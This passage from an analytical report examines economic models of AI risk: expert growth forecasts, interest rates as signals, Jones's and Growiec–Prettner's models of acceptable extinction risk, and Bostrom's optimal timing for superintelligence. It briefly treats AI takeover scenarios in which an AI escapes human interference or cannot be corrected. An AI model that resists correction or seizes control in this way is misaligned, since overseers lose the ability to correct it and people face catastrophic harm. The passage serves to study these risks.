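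Economists forecast only 4% growth in the rapid scenario, despite how capable AI is in it, because firms took decades to make full use of electricity and personal computers. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips to hold growth back. The productivity data don't yet contradict them. The San Francisco Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* reports that total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy turns labour and capital into output, has grown by 1.11% a year since ChatGPT appeared, against a historical average of 1.23%.

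Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about whether such AI will arrive. The 2023 debate on AI risk had a similar result.

In the tenth wave of LEAP, conducted in June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about growth in groups of countries instead of the United States alone. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and sees a one-in-ten chance that they grow by 10% or more. For emerging and developing economies, the median forecast is close to 6%, about what they averaged in the 2000s. Some respondents feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and deprive poorer ones of the usual route out of poverty.

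The 5% is higher than the economists' 3.5% partly because LEAP asks different people. When LEAP included the American growth question in February 2026, its experts' median for 2050 under rapid progress was also 5%, but the median among its economists was 4%. Economists made up 23% of those experts, compared with 57% in the survey by Karger and colleagues.

### Whether the forecasts count catastrophe

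Karger and colleagues describe their overall forecasts as "all-things-considered", so in principle the forecasts include the chance of a catastrophe. A few economists also said existential risk could lower growth if AI progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't specify in its summary of the LEAP results whether the growth forecasts exclude catastrophes.

How a forecaster treats extinction hardly affects her median growth forecast. If she sees a 5% chance of extinction before 2050 and counts it as the worst possible outcome for growth, her overall median is about the 47th percentile of her forecast for worlds where people survive. A growth rate has no meaning once an economy has disappeared, since it would compare zero with zero.

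The level of GDP is easier to adjust. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' forecasts imply US GDP of $54.7 trillion in 2050 with rapid progress, and $43.7 trillion overall. A 5% chance of extinction by then would lower the expected value of the first figure to $52 trillion. Growing 0.2 percentage points more slowly for 25 years would have the same effect, so GDP is a poor measure of how bad a catastrophe would be.

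A 2025 chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas shows extinction as a separate path. The chart, in Wynne and Derr's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, plots American GDP per person since 1870, which has grown by about 1.9% a year, and extends it to 2050 along four paths. One continues the trend, and another adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. In the third, machines learn to produce everything and output soars. In the fourth, machines turn on humanity. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes this path as a line that collapses to zero, labeled "extinction".

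Wynne and Derr call the two extreme paths hypothetical and see little empirical evidence for either. They prefer the estimate of an extra 0.3 points of growth, the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range that runs up to 3 points. This would leave people about 3% richer at the end of the decade than they would otherwise be.

They don't give any path a probability, so the chart can't be turned into a forecast. But even a 3% chance of extinction by 2050 would cancel the entire gain in expected total output on their preferred path.

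### Interest rates as a warning

Financial markets might reveal what investors expect without a survey. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates, the return lenders earn after inflation, would rise if people expected either a boom or extinction.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then, and people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save. In both cases they lend less and try to borrow more, so interest rates rise.

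A standard formula called the Ramsey rule gives the size of the effect when the future is certain:

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another. If ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and consumption grows by 1% a year, the interest rate is 2%, close to the level in rich countries. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the interest rate would be 31%. A yearly risk of extinction has the same effect as greater impatience, so a 1% hazard rate adds one percentage point to the interest rate.

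Investors are unlikely to be certain of either outcome, and the effect is much smaller when they are unsure. Suppose there is some probability that a boom begins now and consumption grows by 30% a year for a decade, and that otherwise it grows by 1% a year. The table compares the yearly real rate on a ten-year loan in this case with the rate if the possible event is instead extinction within the decade, using the same values of ρ and σ.

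| Chance of the event | Rate if the event is a boom | Rate if the event is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 31% | Nobody would lend |

The two columns are so similar because repayment would be almost worthless to the lender in either case. After the boom, she would be consuming 20 times as much as today and would barely notice the money. No one could therefore tell from high rates which of the two events investors expected.

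A 10% chance of extinction within a decade, the figure Geoffrey Hinton called not unreasonable, would raise the ten-year real interest rate by only about one percentage point. Ordinary differences between countries are larger than that. At the end of 2022 the rate was 1.6% in the United States and −0.2% in the United Kingdom. Low rates are good evidence that investors don't think a boom or extinction is likely soon, but investors could still see a 10% chance of extinction.

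Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using data from up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their expectations of long-run growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. Expected growth explained little of the variation in rates, usually less than 10% when they compared changes in the two. Their evidence on the fear of death comes mostly from studies of individuals. For example, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Few studies have looked at how saving responds to a danger that threatens everyone.

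They also acknowledge several ways the argument could fail. People who think AI might make them rich or take their job could save more as a precaution, which would lower rates. A boom might not reduce the value of an extra dollar if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, or if AI keeps inventing things worth buying. In those last two cases, rates would still rise if investors expected extinction. But neither a boom nor extinction would raise rates if investors failed to see it coming, and markets have no record of predicting anything like either.

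Share prices are even harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, while a boom would raise both future profits and the interest rate investors use to discount them. If σ is 0.5, each extra percentage point of growth adds two percentage points to the interest rate, so the average share price could fall on news of a boom.

Interest rates have since shown no sign of either outcome. In early 2026 the Federal Reserve's main rate was 3.5–3.75% before adjusting for inflation, according to the American Action Forum. That is far below 31%, although a short-term rate set by a central bank is weak evidence of what investors expect in the 2030s. Kevin Warsh, then Donald Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, even argued that AI would allow lower rates by expanding output without raising prices. In a University of Chicago poll of 45 economists, almost 60% expected AI to change the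 neutral rate, which neither stimulates nor slows the economy, by less than 0.2 percentage points over two years.

### When to stop gambling

In 2024, the economist Charles Jones analysed how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. The trade-off is easiest to see in a simple version where the society can use a dangerous AI for as long as it likes and then switch it off.

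While the AI runs, consumption grows at rate g and there is a hazard rate δ of extinction. After T years the society stops, and its survivors live safely at the standard of living they have reached. If u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c a year, and c₀ is consumption today, the society wants to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first term is the chance of surviving T years and the second is the wellbeing of the survivors. Running the AI slightly longer raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more dollar. It also puts everything people have at risk, at a cost of δ × u(c). The society should continue as long as the gain is larger than the cost, or

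u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) < g ÷ δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about six for someone who values her remaining 40 years at $10 million and spends $42,000 a year.

Suppose the AI produces 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The right-hand side is then 10, so a society where a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption should use the AI until it is worth ten. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with a number, θ. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by half if θ is 1 and by three-quarters if θ is 2.

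| Curvature (θ) | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.25 times | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

These round numbers are only illustrative, but they show why curvature matters so much. If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, and wellbeing can never pass a ceiling. If a year of life is worth six at the start, that ceiling is seven. Even unlimited wealth would then raise wellbeing by only a sixth, which can't justify more than a one-in-seven (1 − 6/7) chance of losing everything.

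Curvature doesn't affect whether the society should start. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side would be 5, which is less than 6, and the society should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of θ. Jones also allowed for AI that cures diseases, which gives people another reason to accept some risk.

In 2025 he examined how much society should spend to reduce the danger. The same illustrative numbers give a rough answer for a one-off 1% risk of extinction. If people have 40 years left and value each at six times their yearly consumption, removing the risk is worth about 2.4 years of consumption (0.01 × 6 × 40), or 12% of consumption a year for 20 years. Removing only a tenth of the risk would be worth about 1.2% a year. Both figures count only people alive today and would be higher if they included future generations.

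### Growiec and Prettner's four probabilities

Jones treated the arrival of advanced AI as a single gamble. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also allow for an AI that seems safe at first and causes extinction later. They write the probability of doom as

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Each term is conditional on the earlier steps:

- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within some chosen period. They define it strictly, as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people.
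- p₂ is the chance that it then takes over, making the most important decisions without any possibility of human interference.
- p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals at the takeover can't be corrected later. It might, for instance, keep pursuing growth after the side effects had become deadly.

Suppose the four probabilities are 70%, 90%, 40% and 60%. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, transformative AI arrives in 700 and takes over in 630. In 252 of those, its goals are bad from the start. In the other 378, its goals start out good, but in 227 the AI can't be corrected and doom comes later. Doom therefore occurs in 479 worlds, or about 48%. In the remaining 151 worlds with a takeover, people enjoy what Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia", an economy that grows far faster than any in history.

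In their model, an AI takeover leads to both the best and the worst outcomes, and without one there is neither a growth explosion nor any existential risk from AI. They reason that an economy can't grow at machine speed if humans have to make the decisions, and that competition would push firms and governments to hand those decisions over to AI.

The same p(doom) can therefore go with very different chances of abundance. The table lists some of their scenarios and the chance of abundance each implies.

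| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | Chance of abundance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 95% | 100% | 100% | – | 95% | 0% |
| Aligned ASI Possible | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% | 15% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 6% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 65% |
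| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% | 1.6% |
| We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Growiec and Prettner chose the components so that each total roughly matches a well-known estimate, such as Elon Musk's for the Grok scenario and Yann LeCun's for the last row. The components are their own guesses, and they know of no survey that has asked experts for them. The Grok and radically agnostic scenarios have similar p(doom)s, but abundance is about ten times as likely in the Grok scenario, so someone who accepts it has far more reason to press ahead.

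### How much risk their planner accepts

Growiec and Prettner then imagine a benevolent planner who must choose between a takeover and a safe world that grows by 1.75% a year for ever. In their main case a takeover raises growth to 30% a year, and the planner discounts future wellbeing by 3% a year. If p is the chance that everyone dies immediately, the planner accepts the gamble when

(1 − p) × welfare with abundance > welfare without AI

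The next table gives the highest risk the planner accepts in three situations: immediate extinction with some probability, certain extinction at a known date, and a hazard rate that rises with consumption towards a limit.

| Curvature (θ) | Chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | Limit on the yearly hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years after takeover | 8.9% |
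| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 0.009% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 0.00004% |

When θ is 0.7, wellbeing in the boom grows faster than the planner discounts it, so total wellbeing is infinite and any chance of getting it outweighs a finite alternative. Growiec and Prettner consider a θ of 1.5 realistic, because most estimates of how individuals treat risk put θ above 1. They therefore conclude that the planner should avoid transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe.

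Patience can make a planner more or less willing to accept the prospect of extinction. With θ at 1, a planner who discounts the future by 1% a year accepts a 69% chance of immediate extinction, while one who discounts it by 5% accepts only 34%, because the patient planner cares more about the long boom that would follow if everyone survived. If extinction is certain to come later, the patient planner insists on at least 85 years before it happens, and the impatient one on only 30.

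They also ask what people living with a risky AI would pay to make it safe. Even with θ at 1, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. For comparison, they cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. They conclude that society is vastly underinvesting.

### Weak points in the welfare results

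The very low figures for θ above 1 depend heavily on an assumption about how good life is today. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, life has no value at a subsistence level of consumption, which they set to 1. Their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. If today's consumption is $47,000 a year, life would be worth living on anything above $1 a year.

With θ at 1.5, people today then already have 99.5% of the greatest wellbeing that any amount of wealth could bring, so a boom could add almost nothing. Under the formula, a year of life is also worth about 430 times a year's consumption. For someone with 40 years to live who consumes $47,000 a year, a one-in-a-million risk of death would be equivalent to losing about $800. If a year of life were worth six times a year's consumption instead, the same risk would be equivalent to losing about $11.

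The table shows the acceptable chance of immediate extinction, recalculated on the assumption that a year of life today is worth six times consumption, whatever the curvature. Everything else is the same as in the main case.

| Curvature (θ) | Value of a year of life implied by their formula | Acceptable risk, as published | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six times consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
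| 1 | 11 times consumption | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 times | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 times | 0.001% | 8% |

Greater curvature still lowers the acceptable risk, as in the simpler model. But a planner with θ = 1.5 who estimated the risk at 10% would reject the gamble using the published figures and accept it using the recalculated ones. Anyone who claims that AI must be almost perfectly safe therefore needs a better argument for the value they assign to life today.

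Assuming 30% growth raises the acceptable risk. With θ at 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts a 45% chance of immediate extinction for 30% growth, but only a 9% chance for 5% growth, the rate LEAP's median expert expects in advanced economies if AI progress is rapid. Growiec and Prettner also assume unusually low growth without a takeover. They expect transformative AI under human control to raise growth somewhat, but their welfare comparison leaves this out and uses 1.75%. If people could have 5% growth while keeping control, the planner with θ at 1 would accept about a 40% risk for 30% growth.

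The planner also cannot choose to wait. In a version of the model that allows waiting, with θ at 1, a five-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of immediate extinction from 10% to 4%, but a ten-year delay is not worthwhile even if it removes the risk completely. With a higher θ, people lose much less by waiting for a boom, so longer delays are easier to justify.

The willingness to pay is also less surprising given the assumed growth rate. People who gave up 87.5% of their consumption would be left with an eighth of it, but at 30% growth they would be back to today's level in about seven years. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a country growing at 2.5% should spend. The calculation also assumes that the money removes the whole risk. Nobody knows how much an extra billion dollars of research would reduce the risk, and without that figure the model can't be used to set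 a budget.

Growiec and Prettner argue that even someone as relaxed about AI risk as LeCun should want to spend at least 10% of consumption on safety. To get this figure, they set p₃ and p₄ at 1% each, which gives about a 2% chance of doom once an AI has taken over. But their own scenario for LeCun puts the chance of a takeover at only 0.5% and his p(doom) at 0.01%, so the 10% applies only if he already knows a takeover is coming. Anyone who compares a personal p(doom) with the planner's limits likewise needs to use the chance of doom given a takeover.

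The welfare calculation also simplifies by treating every failure as extinction, with no wellbeing afterwards, even though its p(doom) includes permanent disempowerment. Ryan Greenblatt expects only about a quarter of AI takeovers to kill everyone, so on his view many of these futures would still contain living people. How bad those futures would be depends on freedom and control, which a model based on consumption can't measure.

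Growiec and Prettner acknowledge several other limits. Their model uses one number, θ, to describe both how people spread consumption over their lives and how much existential risk humanity should accept, though there is no strong reason why the two should match. The model leaves out inequality, although the economists in the 2026 survey expected the richest tenth of American households to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, up from 71% in 2023. It also leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would add to the danger, and the chance that AI protects people from pandemics or nuclear war, which would reduce it.

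They also doubt that anyone like their planner will make the decision. A few company executives and political leaders will probably choose for everyone else, under pressure from rivals. Their careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk, and in the model, lowering θ from 1.5 to 1 raises the acceptable chance of extinction from 0.28% to 45%.

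## Life extension and the risk worth taking

In the growth models, extra wealth justifies little risk for people who already live well. Extra years of life can justify much more, because these people still want to stay alive, but forecasts of how many years AI would add differ enormously. LEAP's median expert expects American life expectancy to be 95 in 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people would live about another 1,400 years if superintelligence went well. With that much to gain, launching superintelligence would raise the life expectancy of people now alive unless the chance of extinction was above 97%, a limit that would fall to about 20% if the gain were a decade.

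### Two forecasts of lifespan

In LEAP's tenth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about life expectancy. It is now 79 in the United States, and the median expert expects it to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 95 if it is rapid. The 16-year rise in the rapid scenario would be only slightly larger than the 13 years that Americans gained between 1946 and 2023, even though AI in that scenario can match or surpass the best humans by 2030. Some forecasters reasoned that the United States could catch up with places such as Monaco and San Marino, where people already live longer. Many expected the gains to depend on income.

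These are period life expectancies, the average age at which people would die if they faced one year's death rates throughout their lives. A catastrophe in 2050 would hardly affect the figure for 2100 if survivors had recovered by then, and there would be no figure if humanity were extinct. The forecasts therefore describe worlds in which people are still alive in 2100.

The experts also expect rapid progress to save lives sooner. Their median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 is 500,000 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. But in the previous wave, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 830 million people, so the difference of four percentage points amounts to at least 33 million expected deaths, about 29 times the difference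 in deaths from the three diseases in 2050. This doesn't settle whether rapid progress is worthwhile, because the three diseases cause only a small share of all deaths and speed may not cause all of the added risk.

Bostrom bases his 1,400-year figure on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year in rich countries. If medicine could keep everyone at that rate forever, they would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). He considers this conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections.

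Lifespans could get so long because ageing causes most deaths, and the risk of dying rises exponentially with age. A 70-year-old American can now expect to live 15 more years. Coey (2026) calculates that she could expect about 50 if her risk of dying stopped rising. Naked mole-rats seem to age roughly this way, but nobody knows how to make humans do so. Rapamycin, the most effective drug in a large American programme of mouse trials, extends life by about 10%.

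The forecasts of 95 and 1,400 are compatible. LEAP's experts gave a median for worlds with rapid progress, while Bostrom assumes that superintelligence exists, does what people want and defeats ageing. An expert could put the chance of all that at 10% and still give 95 as her median.

### The 97% threshold

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he estimates that the average living person has about 40 years left. If p is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises their expected remaining life when

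(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any p below 97.1% (1 − 40/1,400). At p = 90%, for example, the average person would probably die at once, but her remaining life expectancy would be 140 years, 3.5 times the current 40.

If success gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the threshold would be 33% (1 − 40/60). With LEAP's extra decade, it would be 20% (1 − 40/50). Even 20% is too high, because the extra decade reflects a difference between death rates in 2100, when most people alive today will have died.

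The threshold depends on the mean lifespan, so a small chance of a very long life can raise it a lot. Suppose someone thinks success would probably give people 50 more years, but sees a 10% chance that it would give them 1,400. The mean is 185 years and the threshold is 78%. If she sees only a 1% chance of 1,400 years, the threshold is 37%. LEAP's median isn't enough to tell which of these is closer to what the experts believe.

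A more general version uses hazard rates. If the yearly chance of death is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that chance, so 40 years corresponds to a hazard of 2.5%. Let m₀ be the hazard before superintelligence and m₁ the hazard after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

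p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97.1% to 98.6% for a lifespan of 1,400 years and from 33% to 67% for one of 60 years. Quality of life therefore affects the threshold most when the gain in lifespan is modest.

LEAP's experts don't expect people to feel that life is twice as good. People around the world rated their lives at 5.44 on average in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of the panel's median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6, and none was above 6.1, whatever the speed of AI progress. People may judge their lives against what they are used to, so these ratings might not reflect real improvements in health.

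An average lifespan also doesn't always show who benefits. If one person in ten got 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, the mean would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77%, even though nine in ten people would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

### When to launch

Researchers might make superintelligence safer if its developers waited, but people would die of other causes in the meantime. Bostrom models this by assuming that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year. If r is the continuous rate of that fall, people now alive live longest on average if the launch happens when the risk has dropped to

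p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Suppose the risk of catastrophe at launch starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by five percentage points, while 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes, so the wait is worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to 18.6%, another year would cut it by only about two points. During that year 2.5% of people would still die of ordinary causes, and each would have had an 81% chance of surviving the launch, so waiting would lose about as many lives as it saved, on average. The best time to launch is therefore after 9.4 years.

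The table gives some of the optimal delays from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each column adds an assumption to those before it, except the last, which gives the risk remaining at launch under all of them.

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Counting years of life only | Discounting the future by 3% a year | Life twice as good after launch | Extra years worth gradually less | Risk at launch |
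|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No delay | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
| 50% | 1% | No delay | 29.1 years | No delay | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4.2% |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years | 58.1% |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years | 21.4% |

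The best delay is short when safety improves quickly, because the risk is soon low. It can also be short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. In the simplest version of the model, if the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch at once.

Discounted at 3% a year, 1,400 years of life count as about 33, and 40 years count as about 18. If safety never improved, this discounting would lower the highest risk of catastrophe worth accepting from 97% to 44%. Discounting always favours a later launch when superintelligence only lengthens life. If superintelligence also makes life much better, a high enough discount rate favours an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life to begin sooner.

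The last assumption reflects aversion to risk, since few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying now. Bostrom uses a figure from health studies that makes a doubled lifespan worth about 1.67 times as much as the original. Economists usually assume that the value of additional consumption falls off much faster than this.

Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which probably makes waiting look worse than it is. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but far fewer people die each year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the 8.3 billion people alive. If the formula uses 0.75%, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 20 years instead of 9.4. The right answer is somewhere in between, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

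The best launch date also depends on a person's age. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the formula gives a delay of 2.5 years for someone with 15 years left to live and 12.7 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch. He also argues that a society that prioritizes the worst off should launch sooner.

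In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety improves fastest after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the real system. In one example, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that, so it nearly halves in the first 16 months. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If it starts at 80%, the best pause lasts 6.3 years. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly towards AGI and pausing before deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on the early burst of safety progress, which nobody has observed, and on someone being able to pause at that point. He also warns that a badly run pause could push development into secret or military programmes.

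### Jones's model with lower death rates

Charles Jones's growth model gives a similar result when AI also prolongs life. If AI halved death rates, the acceptable risk of extinction would rise from 4% to 25% or more, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*. Markus Academy (2023), a summary of a talk by Jones, also reports that lower mortality makes the acceptable risk much higher.

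Suppose the yearly death rate falls from 1% to 0.5% and the planner discounts the future by 1% a year. The value of a person's future is proportional to one divided by the sum of the two rates, so the planner accepts up to a 25% risk of catastrophe (1 − 1.5/2). Consumption doesn't appear in the calculation because the planner is trading one risk of death, such as cancer, for another, so it makes no difference how quickly the benefit of extra wealth diminishes.

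Halving the death rate in this example doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, because the rate is the same at every age. The gain would be much smaller for real people. By Coey's figures, a 70-year-old's yearly risk of death is about 2%, nearly 30 times that of a healthy 20-year-old, so the risk doubles roughly every ten years. Halving it at every age would give people the risk of someone about ten years younger and add roughly a decade to their lives.

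LEAP's rapid and slow scenarios differ by about a decade of life. Adding a decade to 40 remaining years would justify a risk of only 14% at the same 1% discount rate, so Jones's 25% is too high for the gains LEAP's experts expect.

### Lifespan and p(doom) have different effects

The next table applies Bostrom's formulas to several lifespans, starting from 40 remaining years. The first two results are for a choice between launching now and never launching. The other two are for a risk that falls by a tenth each year, without discounting.

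| Remaining years if the launch succeeds | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | The same with 3% discounting | Risk at which to launch after waiting | Delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 9% | 3.8% | 24 years |
| 60 | 33% | 15% | 6.4% | 20 years |
| 100 | 60% | 27% | 11.5% | 14 years |
| 1,400 | 97% | 44% | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| No limit | 100% | 45% | 19.2% | 9.1 years |

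The assumed lifespan helps determine how much risk is acceptable, while p(doom) determines whether the present risk is above that level and how long it would take to fall that far. For example, doubling the starting risk from 25% to 50% adds 6.6 years to the delay, whether people would live 60 more years or 1,400.

If the choice is to launch now or never, assuming a 1,400-year lifespan makes most disagreement about p(doom) irrelevant, because launching is worthwhile at any risk below 97%. Estimates of 10%, 50% and 90% all favor launching. With LEAP's extra decade, only the 10% estimate does. If waiting is possible, the assumed lifespan can change whether to launch now or wait, even when the risk is low. Someone who starts at 10% should launch at once for a 1,400-year lifespan but wait nine years for an extra decade.

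One reader of Bostrom's paper objected that its lifespan of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that a million or a billion years would have favoured immediate launch in all but extreme cases. That conclusion holds if the alternative is never launching, but a longer lifespan hardly changes the best time to launch. With no limit on lifespan, someone facing a starting risk of 50% should still wait nine years.

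A published p(doom) can't be used directly in these formulas, because p in them is the chance that a launch today, with no further safety work, would kill everyone.

### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which here means counting only benefits and harms to people who already exist. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that even those people want things the calculation leaves out. They want their children to be happy, for example, and they don't want the world to end. Another reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

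Bostrom replied that he does not hold this view all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more complex moral outlook, so its implications are worth working out. In his view, concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He agreed that a wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis, which he had set aside. He argued that governments behave more as if they cared about present citizens than about everyone who might ever live.

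Even a modest concern for future generations changes the results a lot. One reader tested this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who comes later. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best date for people now alive is in about nine years, when the risk is 32% and their average remaining life is 774 years. If they accepted 697 years instead, they could wait about 22 years, by which time the risk of extinction would have halved to 16%.

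### A certain death for most people

Bostrom explains in a footnote that p can also stand for the expected share of people the launch kills. The same threshold therefore applies to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people while the rest get 1,400 years of life.

One reader argued that almost everyone would find the second deal horrifying, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the 3% who survive the second could rebuild. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to distinguish killing people in a lottery from allowing a technology to develop, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives.

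His reply is fair about the simple model. The later models add discounting, quality of life and the falling value of extra years, but they still value a launch only by each living person's own prospects. Those prospects are the same in both deals if the victims are chosen at random, so the deals have equal value in these models too. They are also equal for Jones's planner if it is a total utilitarian, adding up everyone's wellbeing. According to Markus Academy, such a planner treats the death of 10% of people like a 10% chance that everyone dies.

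The footnote also affects how the threshold applies to AI takeover. Ryan Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of the people now living. If the survivors could all live another 1,400 years, average remaining life expectancy would rise to 700 years even if a takeover were certain. Bostrom recognises this and says the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could be as high as 100%. But survivors might not get those years, or might not want them. His formula requires life after the launch to have positive value, so it can't represent a future worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

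### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom writes that if age-related decline were about to slow by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people now alive would still be there to benefit. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a slowdown is, and several readers thought he had neglected the chance that ordinary medicine will defeat ageing.

Suppose, as a rough calculation, that there were a 30% chance that people now alive would get 1,400 more years without superintelligence. Their expected remaining life would then be 448 years (0.3 × 1,400 + 0.7 × 40), and the now-or-never threshold would fall from 97% to 68%. With a 10% chance, it would fall only to 87%.

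Bostrom agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that it has been slow so far. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early. LEAP's forecast of 85 with slow AI progress gives him some support, because it suggests experts don't expect ordinary medicine to defeat ageing this century. But their forecast of 95 with rapid progress suggests they don't expect AI to do so either.

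### Use as a guide to policy

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström fears that politicians or AI executives will treat Bostrom's paper as advice. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, counts Bostrom among the main influences on his views. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey argument, in which an author invites readers to draw a bold conclusion and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold conclusion is that developers should hurry, and the modest one is that they should hurry if the only thing that matters is how long existing people live.

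Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper in the way Häggström fears, Bostrom said that was plausible. Bostrom states the restriction to existing people in the paper's subtitle and abstract. But he also makes unqualified claims that readers could easily repeat without that restriction, such as that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette.

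Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence, and doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in return for living to 1,000. Kulveit had made the related point that the comparison with surgery leaves out what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that people can study the trade-offs without deciding who should make the choice. A calculation of average life expectancy can inform that choice but can't show that people would agree to the risk.

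## Nanotechnology and space development as outcome, cause and protection

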